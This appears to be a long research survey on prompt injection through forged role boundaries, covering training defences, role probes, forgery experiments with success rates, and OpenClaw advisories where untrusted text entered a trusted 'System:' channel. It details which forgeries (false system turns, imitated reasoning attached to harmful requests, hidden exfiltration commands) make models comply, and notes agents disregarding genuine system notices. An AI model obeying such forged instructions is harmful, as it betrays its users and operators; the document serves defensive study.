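A reserved token has no built-in authority, so developers have to train the model to treat the text before and after it differently. The best-known method is the *instruction hierarchy*, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. They fine-tuned a model (continued its training on selected examples) to give priority to instructions from more trusted roles. Yeung describes typical examples, in which a user tries to get round the system prompt and the answer follows the system prompt anyway.

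Also in 2024, Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed StruQ, short for structured queries, which applied a similar idea to outside data. They put the instruction and the data in separate parts of the prompt, marked the parts with special tokens and fine-tuned the model to ignore instructions in the data part. A filter removed any delimiters from the data. Ahmed and colleagues note that the markers offer no guarantee with a model that has not had this training.

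*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested StruQ on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following tasks, between 55% and 94% of attacks succeeded without a defence. None succeeded after full StruQ training, but the models' ordinary answers got worse. On Llama 3 8B, a judging model preferred the model's answers over reference answers 33.8% of the time before training and 27.9% after.

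Such training can also teach models to rely on shortcuts. Zihao Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuned models identified roles through cues such as the type of task or how near a passage was to the start of the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) cites this as a failure of genuine role understanding. A model that treats whatever comes first as the system prompt may do well in tests that always put the system prompt first, without having learned what the markers mean.

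Wang and colleagues responded by marking role boundaries in the position numbers, which encode each token's place in the sequence. A jump in the numbers at a boundary makes the tokens on either side further apart for the model than they are in the text. An email cannot contain such a jump because the software assigns the positions, but the model still has to learn what the jump means.

### A role signal on every token

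A boundary token marks only the point where a role begins, so the model must track the role through everything that follows. *Role embeddings* put the information on every token instead. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE, 2025) adds a learned vector to each token's own vector to show whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. ASIDE (2026) builds separate representations for instructions and data into the model. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds the signal to the model's internal values as well as its input. In all these methods, software assigns the role according to where the text came from, so a closing marker forged in an email does not change the signal on the words after it.

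Yang and colleagues tested ISE and ASIDE against forged boundaries. They used three published models that had the same base and instruction training and differed only in how they separated instructions from data.

| Test | No added separation | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks answered correctly | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Injected instruction without markers | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
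| Misspelled markers | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Forged turn, reserved tokens | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Forged turn, ordinary tokens | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Forged system message, reserved tokens | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Forged system message, ordinary tokens | 66.6% | 63.2% | 0.0% |

All rows except the first give attack success. ASIDE stopped nearly all the attacks, even when the forger could produce real reserved tokens, but the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks was 11.4 points lower. ISE barely reduced accuracy and made most types of forgery less successful. It still let through 63.2% of forged system messages written in ordinary tokens, three times as many as with reserved tokens. The comparison covers one base model, simple tasks and attacks that the researchers had not adapted to either method.

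### Learned delimiters on an unchanged model

Retraining a whole model is expensive, and an operator may not want to alter its general behaviour. LTBD, short for Learnable Trust-Boundary Delimiters, adds just four tokens to the vocabulary, which mark the beginning and end of the instruction and of the outside data. Zhao and colleagues train only the vectors of these four tokens and leave the rest of the model as it was. For each training example with an injected instruction, they minimise

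loss = −log p(good) − λ log σ(β[log p(good) − log p(bad)])

Here p(good) is the probability of the answer the model gave before the injection, and p(bad) is the probability of the answer it gave to the injected text without a defence. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ and β set the strength of the second term. The first term keeps the model's normal answer likely, and the second pushes its probability above that of the attacker's answer. Half of the training examples contain no attack and use only the first term.

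On AlpacaFarm, no standard attack succeeded on any of the four models, and answer quality stayed close to that of the undefended models or improved. On CyberSecEval2, another test suite, between 1.8% and 12.7% of attacks still succeeded. The position of the tokens mattered as well as their training. In a simpler version that used only the first term of the loss, 23.1% of AlpacaFarm attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded when all four tokens were at the start of the prompt, compared with 0.5% when they were at the boundaries.

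Zhao and colleagues also tested forgers who knew the four delimiters and wrote false ones around their instruction, in five different arrangements. The most successful arrangement worked in 0% to 0.48% of attempts, depending on the model. The researchers had used the same five arrangements in training, so the test does not show how well the delimiters resist unfamiliar forgeries. They attribute the result to the delimiters' learned vectors, which copying the spelling does not reproduce. That explanation holds only if the tokenizer encodes the forged delimiters as ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues did not test forgeries built from ordinary tokens with similar vectors, which defeated the tokenizer defence on three of four models in experiments by Zhan, Song and colleagues.

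### Separate input streams

Another design replaces the single sequence of tokens with parallel streams, one for each role. In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models that, at each step, read the next token of every input stream and produce the next token of every output stream. Each stream has its own position count, and the model adds a learned vector to every token to identify its stream. The main purpose is speed, because the model can read, think and answer at the same time. The researchers also report greater resistance to prompt injection, which they attribute to a clearer signal of which text is input and which the model wrote itself.

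In such a design, the office agent could receive notices in one stream and emails in another. The software does not need tokens to separate the streams, so even if an email contained a forged boundary, everything the sender wrote would stay in the email stream. The model could still obey a request in an email, because it attends to all the streams when it chooses its next action.

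## Whether models judge a message's origin by its marker or by its appearance

Correct tokenization keeps reserved tokens out of an email, and separate streams keep the whole email apart from the software's notices. These measures protect the office agent only if the model uses the marker to decide whose instructions to follow. If it goes by appearance instead, a line in a tool result that reads like a notice has the effect of one. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue that current models go by appearance. Edelman and colleagues find that models use both the marker and appearance, in proportions that vary by model.

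A model can obey the forged line in the office email for two reasons. It may internally represent the line as a message from the user or the operator, which Ye and colleagues call *role confusion*. Or it may correctly represent the line as part of an email and follow it anyway. Clearer markers help only against role confusion, so researchers have tried to measure which role a model assigns to a passage as well as what the model does next.

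### The case for appearance

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that estimates some property of the text from a weighted sum of these numbers. Ye and colleagues trained probes to estimate the role of each token:

Userness(t) = P(role is user | activations at token t)

Each of the other roles, and the model's own reasoning, has a corresponding score. To train the probe, the researchers took passages of ordinary web text and enclosed each one in every role's markers in turn. The words were the same each time, so the probe could only learn how the markers change the activations.

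They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes on gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside one user message, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. In a larger test, they took users' messages from 200 real conversations and placed them inside a tool result to imitate an injection.

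| Model | Userness in a user message | Userness in a tool result | Toolness in a tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points in the tool result. If the probe had followed the true role, Userness would have fallen to nearly zero.

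Appearance also changed what models did. Ye and colleagues wrote false reasoning in the style of the target model and attached it to 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests without the false reasoning and 60% on average with it. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones, but when another model reworded the false reasoning and kept its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing the single phrase "The user" lowered success from 61% to 42%, and turning clipped fragments into ordinary sentences lowered it to 26%.

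Another experiment tested something closer to a forged notice. The researchers put one fixed command, to send out a secret file, into 212 frames and hid it in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Frames that explicitly stated that the text came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. In 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the commands in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. A plain label can therefore influence a model even though it doesn't prove where the text came from.

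The probes' score for system text fell steadily with a passage's distance from the start of the input, and real system markers inserted later made no difference. A genuine notice halfway through a session might therefore register only weakly as system text.

Real markers may still have an effect despite these findings. Reserved tokens made forged blocks much more successful on most of the models that Zhan, Song and colleagues tested, and style cannot explain the difference because the characters were identical. The probes also cover only four open-weight models, and a probe can pick up a feature that the model computes but does not use. The rise from 2% to 70% is better evidence, and it held when Ye and colleagues controlled for the role each frame named. But the frames also differed in formatting and other ways that could have affected both the score and the outcome.

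### Comparing the forger with the real user

An attack can fail because the model does not accept the forgery, or because it would refuse the request from anyone. Edelman and colleagues separate these cases with a control condition. For each model, they drew over 100 random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo's simulated office. In the control, the real user asks for the first task and, once the agent has finished it, asks for the attacker's task too. In the attack, the user asks only for the first task. The tool result then contains an imitation of the rest of the conversation, with a finished answer from the assistant, a new user message making the attacker's request, and false markers around them. The measure is

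ratio = success rate of the injected request / success rate of the same request from the user

A ratio of 100% means that the forger gets as much obedience as the real user.

| Model | Ratio | Injected request | Request from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
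| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The difference between 103.6% and 100% is within the margin of error, and Edelman and colleagues doubt that Claude Opus 5 favours injected requests. A high ratio can also go with a modest number of successful attacks, since a model that refuses a task whoever requests it still protects the user. Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the attackers' tasks in either condition.

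The experiment permissively assumes that the attacker can insert any characters into the tool result and that the software does not *escape* them, that is, rewrite quotation marks, line breaks and similar characters so that they lose their special function. The false markers still reached the model as ordinary tokens, so the attack did not depend on a faulty tokenizer. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a structured text format, and escapes them in the process. With that setting, the ratio was 86.6% on GPT-5.4, but the attack did not succeed on Claude Opus 5. When the researchers switched to JSON and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the ratios were 82.6% on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Claude Opus 5. Escaping weakened the attack but did not reliably stop it.

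Many AgentDojo requests look suspicious whoever makes them, so Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler set of 24 tasks in five settings, such as bank accounts and calendars. Any task can be the user's or the attacker's, so the content of a request gives little indication of who sent it. Every task ends in a specific tool call. The attack succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and in more than 98% of cases on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded in 72.5% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although this model showed no such resistance on the AgentDojo tasks.

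### Separating wording from structure

These forgeries imitated both a user's wording and the structure of a new message, so their success does not show which cue the models followed. To find out, Edelman and colleagues devised a test called Who Said What. They give a model a conversation, choose a few words that occur only once in it, and ask whether the message containing them was a tool result. They then compare the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

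One version of the test has misleading wording. The researchers join the contents of several consecutive messages from real agent conversations into a single message, with no false markers, so that a passage in the middle reads as if a different sender wrote it. The other version has false structure. The researchers replace the contents of all the messages with random web text, so the wording gives no clue to the sender, and put false markers made of ordinary tokens around part of one message.

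Misleading wording hardly ever caused errors on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but false structure did. GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading wording than with false structure, and Qwen3.5-27B was wrong every time with both. So not every model judges a message's role by style alone. The relative effect of wording and structure within a model is less certain, because Edelman and colleagues tried several kinds of false marker on each model and kept the most effective, which raises the error rates for structure. They also warn that the results are sensitive to the wording of the question.

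In an ordinary conversation, a model could identify the sender by any of three rules, which give different answers only under attack.

| Rule | Misleading wording only | False structure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by the wording | wrong | right | wrong |
| Read the latest role name after any marker, real or false | right | wrong | wrong |
| Read the latest role name after a reserved token | right | right | right |

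A forgery with both cues defeats both of the faulty rules, which would explain why it works on models with quite different weaknesses.

To study how training produces a faulty rule, Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer models on artificial conversations. User messages, tool results and the replies to each drew their tokens from four different probability distributions, so a message's tokens indicated its role. Training had three phases:

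1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers, and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens.
2. In instruction training, reserved tokens marked every message, and the wording always matched the role.
3. In adversarial training, half the conversations contained messages with another role's wording, while the correct reply still depended on the true role.

After instruction training, the models resisted false structure but made errors on misleading wording. After adversarial training, they handled misleading wording well but followed false markers. Forgeries that combined both cues worked before adversarial training and only slightly less well after it. The models' attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones, also shifted from the contents of the message to the latest role name that seemed to begin a message, whether the marker before it was real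 or false.

A hand-built version of such a model makes the gap in the training visible. It gives every user or tool role name a score and reads the one with the highest:

score(j) = κj + β[1 + real(j) + η × fake(j)]

Here j is the name's position, and the term κj favours later names. If the name directly follows a reserved token that opens a message, real(j) is 1, and if it follows an imitation, fake(j) is 1; otherwise they are 0. The large number β makes these markers outweigh position. If η is 0, the model ignores imitations and finds the true role. If η is 1, it accepts the latest name after either kind of marker. In a conversation without imitations, fake(j) is always 0, so η has no effect on the output and training on such conversations cannot correct it. Edelman and colleagues do not prove that training leads to the faulty value, but in pretraining the imitations were the only markers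 and following them was useful.

The researchers checked this explanation on a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B. They gave one copy extra training against misleading wording and another extra training against false markers. The table shows the share of correct answers in Who Said What on attacks left out of this training.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading wording | Trained against false markers |
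|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading wording | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| False markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| False markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist its own kind of attack almost perfectly but gained little resistance to the other. A provider that trains a model mainly on injections in plain wording could therefore get good results on tests of such injections and still leave the model vulnerable to a forged message boundary. The table shows answers to a question about the sender, but an agent may use other cues when it chooses an action.

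### Conflicts between genuine instructions

The same question arises without an attacker when two instructions conflict. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Position, Role or Label?* that an instruction's source usually determines its position in the input, the role of its message and the label in its text. They varied these three separately while keeping the instruction's wording fixed. Their 1,080 scenarios contain up to five incompatible instructions, such as different ways to capitalise a field name, and code determines which one the model followed. They ran 14 open-weight models, most with reasoning both on and off, which gave 26 configurations and nearly 1.9 million replies.

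Real message boundaries had a large effect on which of two conflicting lines these models followed. When both lines were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. Putting the same lines in separate messages, in the same order, lowered that share by 20 to 61 percentage points.

The system role did not reliably add authority, though. In another experiment, the operator's instruction came before a conflicting line, either in the real system message or as labelled text in a user message. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models in all 26 configurations followed the instruction less often when it was in the real system message than when it was labelled text, by 6 to 49 points. This comparison is confounded because the chat templates write the tool descriptions into the system or developer message, so moving the instruction also changed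 its position relative to those descriptions. In formatting tasks, which offered no such tools, no configuration showed the drop.

The two gpt-oss models give the clearest evidence that a role marker works. OpenAI trained them to follow its ranking of system, developer and user messages. When the operator's instruction came last, they followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it was a real developer message, compared with 54% to 63% if it was labelled text in a user message. Order mattered more for Qwen 3, which followed an operator's instruction at the start in only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines. Emails enter the office agent's input long after the system prompt, so with such a model the forged line would have the advantage of coming later. The employee would probably not hear of the conflict either, since at most 2.9% of replies mentioned one or hedged.

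*Control Illusion*, a study of six models, likewise found that separating system and user prompts does not reliably establish which takes priority, even in simple formatting conflicts. Laddha and colleagues report that the study also found that a phrase such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did. This supports the view that models infer authority from the text itself.

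Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, compared the system role with a control that has no difference in role. They used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose, and calculated

system authority = S − F

S is the share of replies that follow the system message when the user's message contradicts it. F is the share that follow the first instruction when the user's message contains both instructions.

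| Model | System authority |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Two Llama models | −0.26 and −0.29 |

The value for Gemma 3 27B is probably near zero because its template has no system role and puts the operator's text into the user's message. The negative values could come from the order of the lines rather than from a model giving the system role less weight. Laddha and colleagues found that the first of two lines has a strong advantage within one message and a much smaller one across messages. F includes that advantage and S may not, so the difference can be negative even if the role has no effect.

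A model that follows the user over the system message may still represent the conflict clearly in its activations. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, but a probe on its activations just before the reply predicted which message it would follow with 97% accuracy. A classifier that used only the kind of conflict and the style of the instructions reached 80%. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues changed the activations in a direction derived from several probes, the share of coherent replies that followed the system message rose from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%. This experiment covers one model and four kinds of conflict, but it is a reason for caution about role probes in general, because a probe can detect a property accurately without identifying what controls the model's behaviour.

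### Detecting forgeries with role probes

The server that builds the model's input can identify the true role of every message, whichever cue the model follows. Edelman and colleagues use this in a detector. A probe estimates from the model's activations whether each token belongs to a tool result. If the probe classifies any part of a real tool result as something else, the detector flags the message.

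The researchers first asked the model whether the user had sent a given passage, which exposed every test injection on two models. They then added an instruction to the injected text to attribute everything to a tool. Detection by this method fell to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B, while the probes still caught every injection because they do not depend on the model's answer.

Ye and colleagues left detection as an open question and trained their probes on single passages of web text. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on whole artificial conversations with correct markers and random tokens as content. They score each message by its highest-scoring token, so an attacker cannot hide a forgery by surrounding it with harmless text.

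With the threshold that worked best on the test data, these probes caught more than 99% of the forgeries on both models with no false alarms. The test counted only forgeries that had caused the model to carry out the attacker's task at least once in eight runs. There were 2,156 harmless samples, so the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 0.14%, or about 140 false alarms per 100,000 harmless emails if the emails resemble the samples. Probes built like those of Ye and colleagues did worse, as did probes trained directly on examples of injections.

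A separate test of a related probe gave much weaker results. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI adapted the method of Ye and colleagues to measure how closely outside text resembles system text. They report the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

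| Model | All attacks | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

The higher scores for successful attacks fit the theory of role confusion. The lower scores overall do not contradict Edelman and colleagues, because Gupta and Tembey used a different probe and a wide mix of injections, many of which don't need to impersonate anyone.

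Probes trained on examples of injections may also learn the wrong features. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) warns that injections in the standard data can be identified by their position, length or formatting, so a probe can score well without learning to recognise attacks. The paper reports that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. Role probes are not trained on such examples, but any probe is more likely to produce a high score by chance on a long message, because it scores more tokens.

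Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so an operator can install a role probe on an open-weight model but has to rely on the provider for a hosted one. The probe also misses every attack in which the model assigns the text to its true role. This happens if the office email openly asks for a file on behalf of a stranger and the agent sends it. It also happens when an attacker forges the sender of an email or adds a false payment to a list, because the model correctly treats this as data from a tool.

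Edelman and colleagues trained their probes to separate tool results from user and assistant messages, and their attacks impersonate the user. They did not train the probes on system messages, so the published error rates do not show how well the probes would catch a forged system notice such as "System: [session ......] [request]".

### An experiment to settle the dispute

None of these studies varies the true role, the structure and the wording independently and then measures what an agent does. For the office agent, such an experiment could start with four versions of one harmless request, like moving a meeting.

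| Version | True role | Appearance | If only the marker matters | If only appearance matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | system | a notice | agent acts | agent acts |
| B | system | part of an ordinary email | agent acts | agent does not act |
| C | tool | a notice | agent does not act | agent acts |
| D | tool | part of an ordinary email | agent does not act | agent does not act |

If each letter also stands for the share of runs in which the agent acts, two numbers describe a model:

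marker effect = (A + B − C − D) / 2

appearance effect = (A + C − B − D) / 2

In a made-up example, shares of 95%, 60%, 50% and 5% give a marker effect of 50 points and an appearance effect of 40. Version C is the forgery, and version B measures how often the agent neglects a genuine message because it does not look like one. Models would probably differ, as they do in Who Said What, so an operator would need the numbers for the model in use.

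The request has to stay in the same position relative to the task and the tool descriptions in all versions, because Laddha and colleagues found that order can outweigh the role. Two aspects of appearance, wording and false markers, also need to be tested separately, since training against one did little against the other. A large appearance effect would still not show whether the model confuses the roles or recognises the email and obeys it anyway. Researchers could test this by changing only the part of the activations that represents the role, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues did for the outcome of a conflict. If the agent then stops obeying version C, role confusion causes the obedience. If the probe's estimate changes but the agent still obeys, the probe measures something that accompanies the decision without controlling it.

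## What a valid marker does and does not establish

Suppose the office agent receives a notice in the correct position, with a valid tag and the system role, and the model recognises all of this. The marker is evidence of the notice's *origin* (who sent it), but it does not establish the sender's *authority* to give this particular order or the *safety* of acting on the content. For example, the backup program can report that a backup has finished, but it has no authority to announce that payments no longer need approval. Even a genuine notice that the program is authorised to send, such as one reporting that a file has changed, may be unsafe to act on because the file's name could contain a stranger's request.

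If the operator's own software puts a valid marker on the wrong text, the marker does not even show where the text came from. OpenClaw, the self-hosted assistant whose wake-up requests reached its trusted "System:" channel, had several faults of this kind in 2026.

### Outside text under a genuine label

OpenClaw can run commands on its owner's computer, read files and send messages. It reports events to its agent as short texts under the label "System:". An operator can also type a command to submit a text of this kind, such as "Deploy finished", the example in OpenClaw's documentation. Four security advisories from April 2026 describe outside text that entered this channel without anyone forging the label.

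One route was the wake hook, an address where another program can send a request that wakes the agent. The caller had to authenticate, so OpenClaw had good evidence of which program was calling. According to OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), an entry in a public software vulnerability database, OpenClaw then put the request's contents into the trusted channel when it should have treated them as an untrusted event. The caller's credentials don't show who wrote those contents, because a mail service with valid credentials may deliver a stranger's email. OpenClaw now tells operators to treat hook contents as untrusted even when they come from systems the operators control.

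OpenClaw also put some output from background programs under the trusted label, according to OSV's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026). When a command on the local computer finished, the code skipped a step that should have lowered the trust level of the command's report. Instructions hidden in the output could then influence later turns of the conversation.

Corgea's *Agent hook events could enqueue trusted system events from unsanitized external input* describes how OpenClaw's agent hooks let outside metadata into trusted events, so an attacker could put instructions in a hook's name. The corrected version cleans the names and marks the events as untrusted before adding them to the queue.

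OpenClaw can also run a scheduled job as a separate agent and pass the result to the main conversation. When an outside request started the job, the main conversation could receive its output as a trusted event, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-57R2-H2WJ-G887* (2026).

| Text that appeared under "System:" | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of wake-hook requests | up to 2026.4.2 | 2026.4.8 | 8.5 |
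| Output of background programs | up to 2026.4.2 | 2026.4.8 | 7.3 |
| Metadata of agent hooks | before 2026.4.10 | 2026.4.10 | 7.5 or 9.3 |
| Output of scheduled jobs | before 2026.4.20 | 2026.4.20 | 5.3 or 6.3; "low" according to the maintainers |

An operator who installed version 2026.4.8 therefore still had two of the four faults. Each route into the channel had its own code, and the maintainers had to fix each one separately.

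The fault in OpenClaw's scheduled jobs occurred because their code left out the setting "trusted: false", which makes an event appear in the model's input as an untrusted system event. OpenClaw treated events without the setting as trusted. The correction keeps the setting and passes it through the functions that deliver the output. If OpenClaw had treated events as untrusted by default, the same mistake would have made some genuine notices look doubtful, but it would not have given an outsider's text the operator's label.

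Assessors disagreed about how serious two of the faults were. For agent hooks, GitLab's *GHSA-7g8c-cfr3-vqqr* (2026) gives a score of 7.5 and assumes that an attacker could tamper with data but not read it. OSV's *CVE-2026-43534* (2026) reproduces a score of 9.3 from the security company VulnCheck, which assumes serious harm from both tampering and disclosure. For scheduled jobs, GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) gives 5.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) reproduces VulnCheck's score of 6.3. The maintainers assumed a little tampering and no disclosure, while VulnCheck assumed a little disclosure and no tampering. GitLab and VulnCheck used different versions of the scoring system, which partly explains the gap. The harm from a wrong label also depends on how the model responds and on what its tools can do.

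### What the maintainers count as a vulnerability

The advisories on wake hooks and background output describe OpenClaw as a local assistant under its user's control, not as a shared service that keeps its customers apart. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* likewise supports one operator, or one mutually trusting team, for each gateway (the central program that connects the agent to its channels and tools). The maintainers close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox (an enclosed environment for running programs). They also reject the idea that the gateway needs a signature on every message to be secure.

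This explains the "low" rating for scheduled jobs, since the wrong label did not bypass authentication, tool policy or the sandbox. The rating is less reassuring under OpenClaw's default settings, which let the agent run commands on the host computer without asking for approval and leave the sandbox off. If the policy already allows a command, an instruction under a false label can use it without bypassing anything. The maintainers' definition is reasonable for sorting bug reports, but an operator has to consider the whole installation.

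An outsider might also type "System:" in an email. OpenClaw encloses outside content in boundary marks that identify it as external. It also removes text that spells out common chat-template tokens, because some self-hosted servers would convert that text into reserved tokens. The documentation does not mention removing or rewriting the plain label "System:", though the code might still do so. An operator can check by sending the agent a harmless line that begins with the label and inspecting the text that reaches the model.

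### A genuine sender without the authority

An attacker can also exploit a correctly identified sender. OpenClaw's gateway can pair with other devices, called nodes, and have them run commands. A node reports back when a command finishes. According to Corgea's *Paired nodes could forge exec lifecycle events without system.run provenance*, the gateway accepted these reports without adequately checking that they belonged to a command it had authorised. To exploit this fault, which scored 7.2, an attacker already had to control a paired node. Version 2026.5.18 fixed it.

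A signature from the node would not have prevented this attack, because whoever controls the node can use its key. The gateway needs to check the report against its own records. For example, it could give each command a random number and accept only one result for each number still awaiting a reply. The node could then report only on commands it had received, though a compromised node could still report false results.

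An event can genuinely come from Slack even though the person who caused it is not allowed to message the agent. OpenClaw lets the owner list who may message the agent, but versions before 2026.2.26 did not apply these lists to certain Slack system events about channel members and messages. GitLab's *GHSA-xgwg-m42c-8q62* (2026) describes how someone not on the list could therefore cause a genuine Slack event to enter the agent's queue. GitHub's reviewers later withdrew this entry because it duplicated another advisory on the same fault.

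Session identifiers have the same limit. The example key in OpenClaw's instructions for submitting an event is "agent:ops:main", which is made up of ordinary names that a stranger might guess. The gateway uses the key to choose which conversation receives the event, and OpenClaw warns against treating it as proof that a sender is authorized. The office agent's 7f3a91 is harder to guess, but even a secret identifier would only link a notice to a session, where several programs with different permissions may write notices.

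### Genuine notices that look forged

An agent can also be too suspicious. In the support thread *Prompt Injection via Telegram pipeline*, the OpenClaw user who suspected forwarded email reported that the agent had recognised a false system message and ignored it. The message, headed "Post-Compaction Audit", told the agent to read a file called WORKFLOW_AUTO.md to restore its operating protocols after memory compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

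OpenClaw's code used to produce a notice with the same heading, the same file name and nearly the same wording as the message in the thread. After each compaction, the code checked whether the agent had read certain startup files and, if not, queued a message telling it to read them. This code appears in OpenClaw's *remove post-compaction audit injection message*, the change that deleted it. The message in the thread was therefore probably genuine. The user had seen it twice that day, which fits a notice that could follow every compaction. But an attacker could have copied the wording from the public code, so the match is not proof.

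The genuine notice looked like an attack. It arrived with the user role, contained an instruction to read a file that does not exist in a standard installation, and showed a raw search pattern where a reader would expect a file name. The maintainers described the notices as "fake system messages" when they removed them. They were also concerned that an attacker could supply the missing file, since the notice would then direct the agent to the attacker's text. If the message was genuine, the agent misjudged its origin but was still right not to act on it.

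Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 sometimes disregard a real system message directly after a tool's output, which is firmer evidence that agents make this error. Neither case shows how often agents do this in everyday use, so an operator should treat it as a design risk and test for it. The operator can send harmless genuine notices wherever the software normally inserts them. If the agent acts on 100 out of 100 notices, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

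A software fault can also leave a genuine notice without its marker, for example if a program times out before attaching the tag. If the validator discards the notice without reporting it, the employee may never learn that a backup failed.

### Weighing the two errors

Someone who sets a rule for doubtful notices has to compare the cost of obeying a forgery with the cost of ignoring a genuine notice. Obeying costs less on average when

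P(forged) × cost of obeying a forgery < P(genuine) × cost of ignoring a genuine notice

Dividing both sides by P(forged) and by the cost of ignoring a genuine notice gives a threshold for the odds:

P(genuine) / P(forged) > cost of obeying a forgery / cost of ignoring a genuine notice

In this made-up example, half of the notices are genuine. The valid marker appears on 99% of genuine notices and 1% of forged ones, so a notice with the marker has a 99% chance of being genuine, and a notice without it has a 1% chance. The agent can also check with the employee, which takes 2 units of time and always reveals whether the notice is genuine.

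| Notice | Cost of obeying a forgery | Cost of ignoring a genuine notice | Odds needed to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sending email until further notice | 5 | 500 | 1 to 100 |
| Upload today's files to a new server | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Payments no longer need approval | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 to 1 |

A genuine order to stop sending email might follow a data leak, so ignoring it could be very harmful. If the agent ignores the genuine notice about payments, the employee only has to keep approving them. The average harm from each error is the harm it does multiplied by its probability.

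| Notice | Marker | Average cost of obeying | Average cost of ignoring | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sending email | valid | 0.05 | 495 | obey |
| Stop sending email | missing | 4.95 | 5 | check |
| Upload to a new server | valid | 10 | 99 | check |
| Upload to a new server | missing | 990 | 1 | ignore |
| Lift payment approval | valid | 100 | 0.99 | ignore |
| Lift payment approval | missing | 9,900 | 0.01 | ignore |

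The same valid marker therefore justifies three different responses. It is enough reason to stop sending email, but not to upload the files without checking. For the payment notice, even with 99% certainty about the origin, obeying would lose 100 units on average, about a hundred times the loss from leaving the approval step in place.

A notice that restricts the agent still needs some evidence behind it. If any email could stop the office agent from sending messages, a stranger could shut it down. In the body of an email, perhaps one apparent notice in a thousand is genuine, so the even starting odds in the example do not apply. At those lower odds, an unmarked request to stop sending email has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being genuine. The average loss from ignoring it falls to 0.005 units, which is less than the loss from checking.

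The wording of a notice can also hide its effect. "Stop sending security alerts" sounds like a restriction, but it removes a protection. A request not to bother the employee with questions does the same. The rule has to be based on how a notice affects the agent's safeguards, not on its wording.

### Written rules for unverified authority

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, says Claude should assume by default that it is not talking to Anthropic and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. If text in the user's turn is presented as coming from the operator or Anthropic, and nothing confirms this, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's level of trust.

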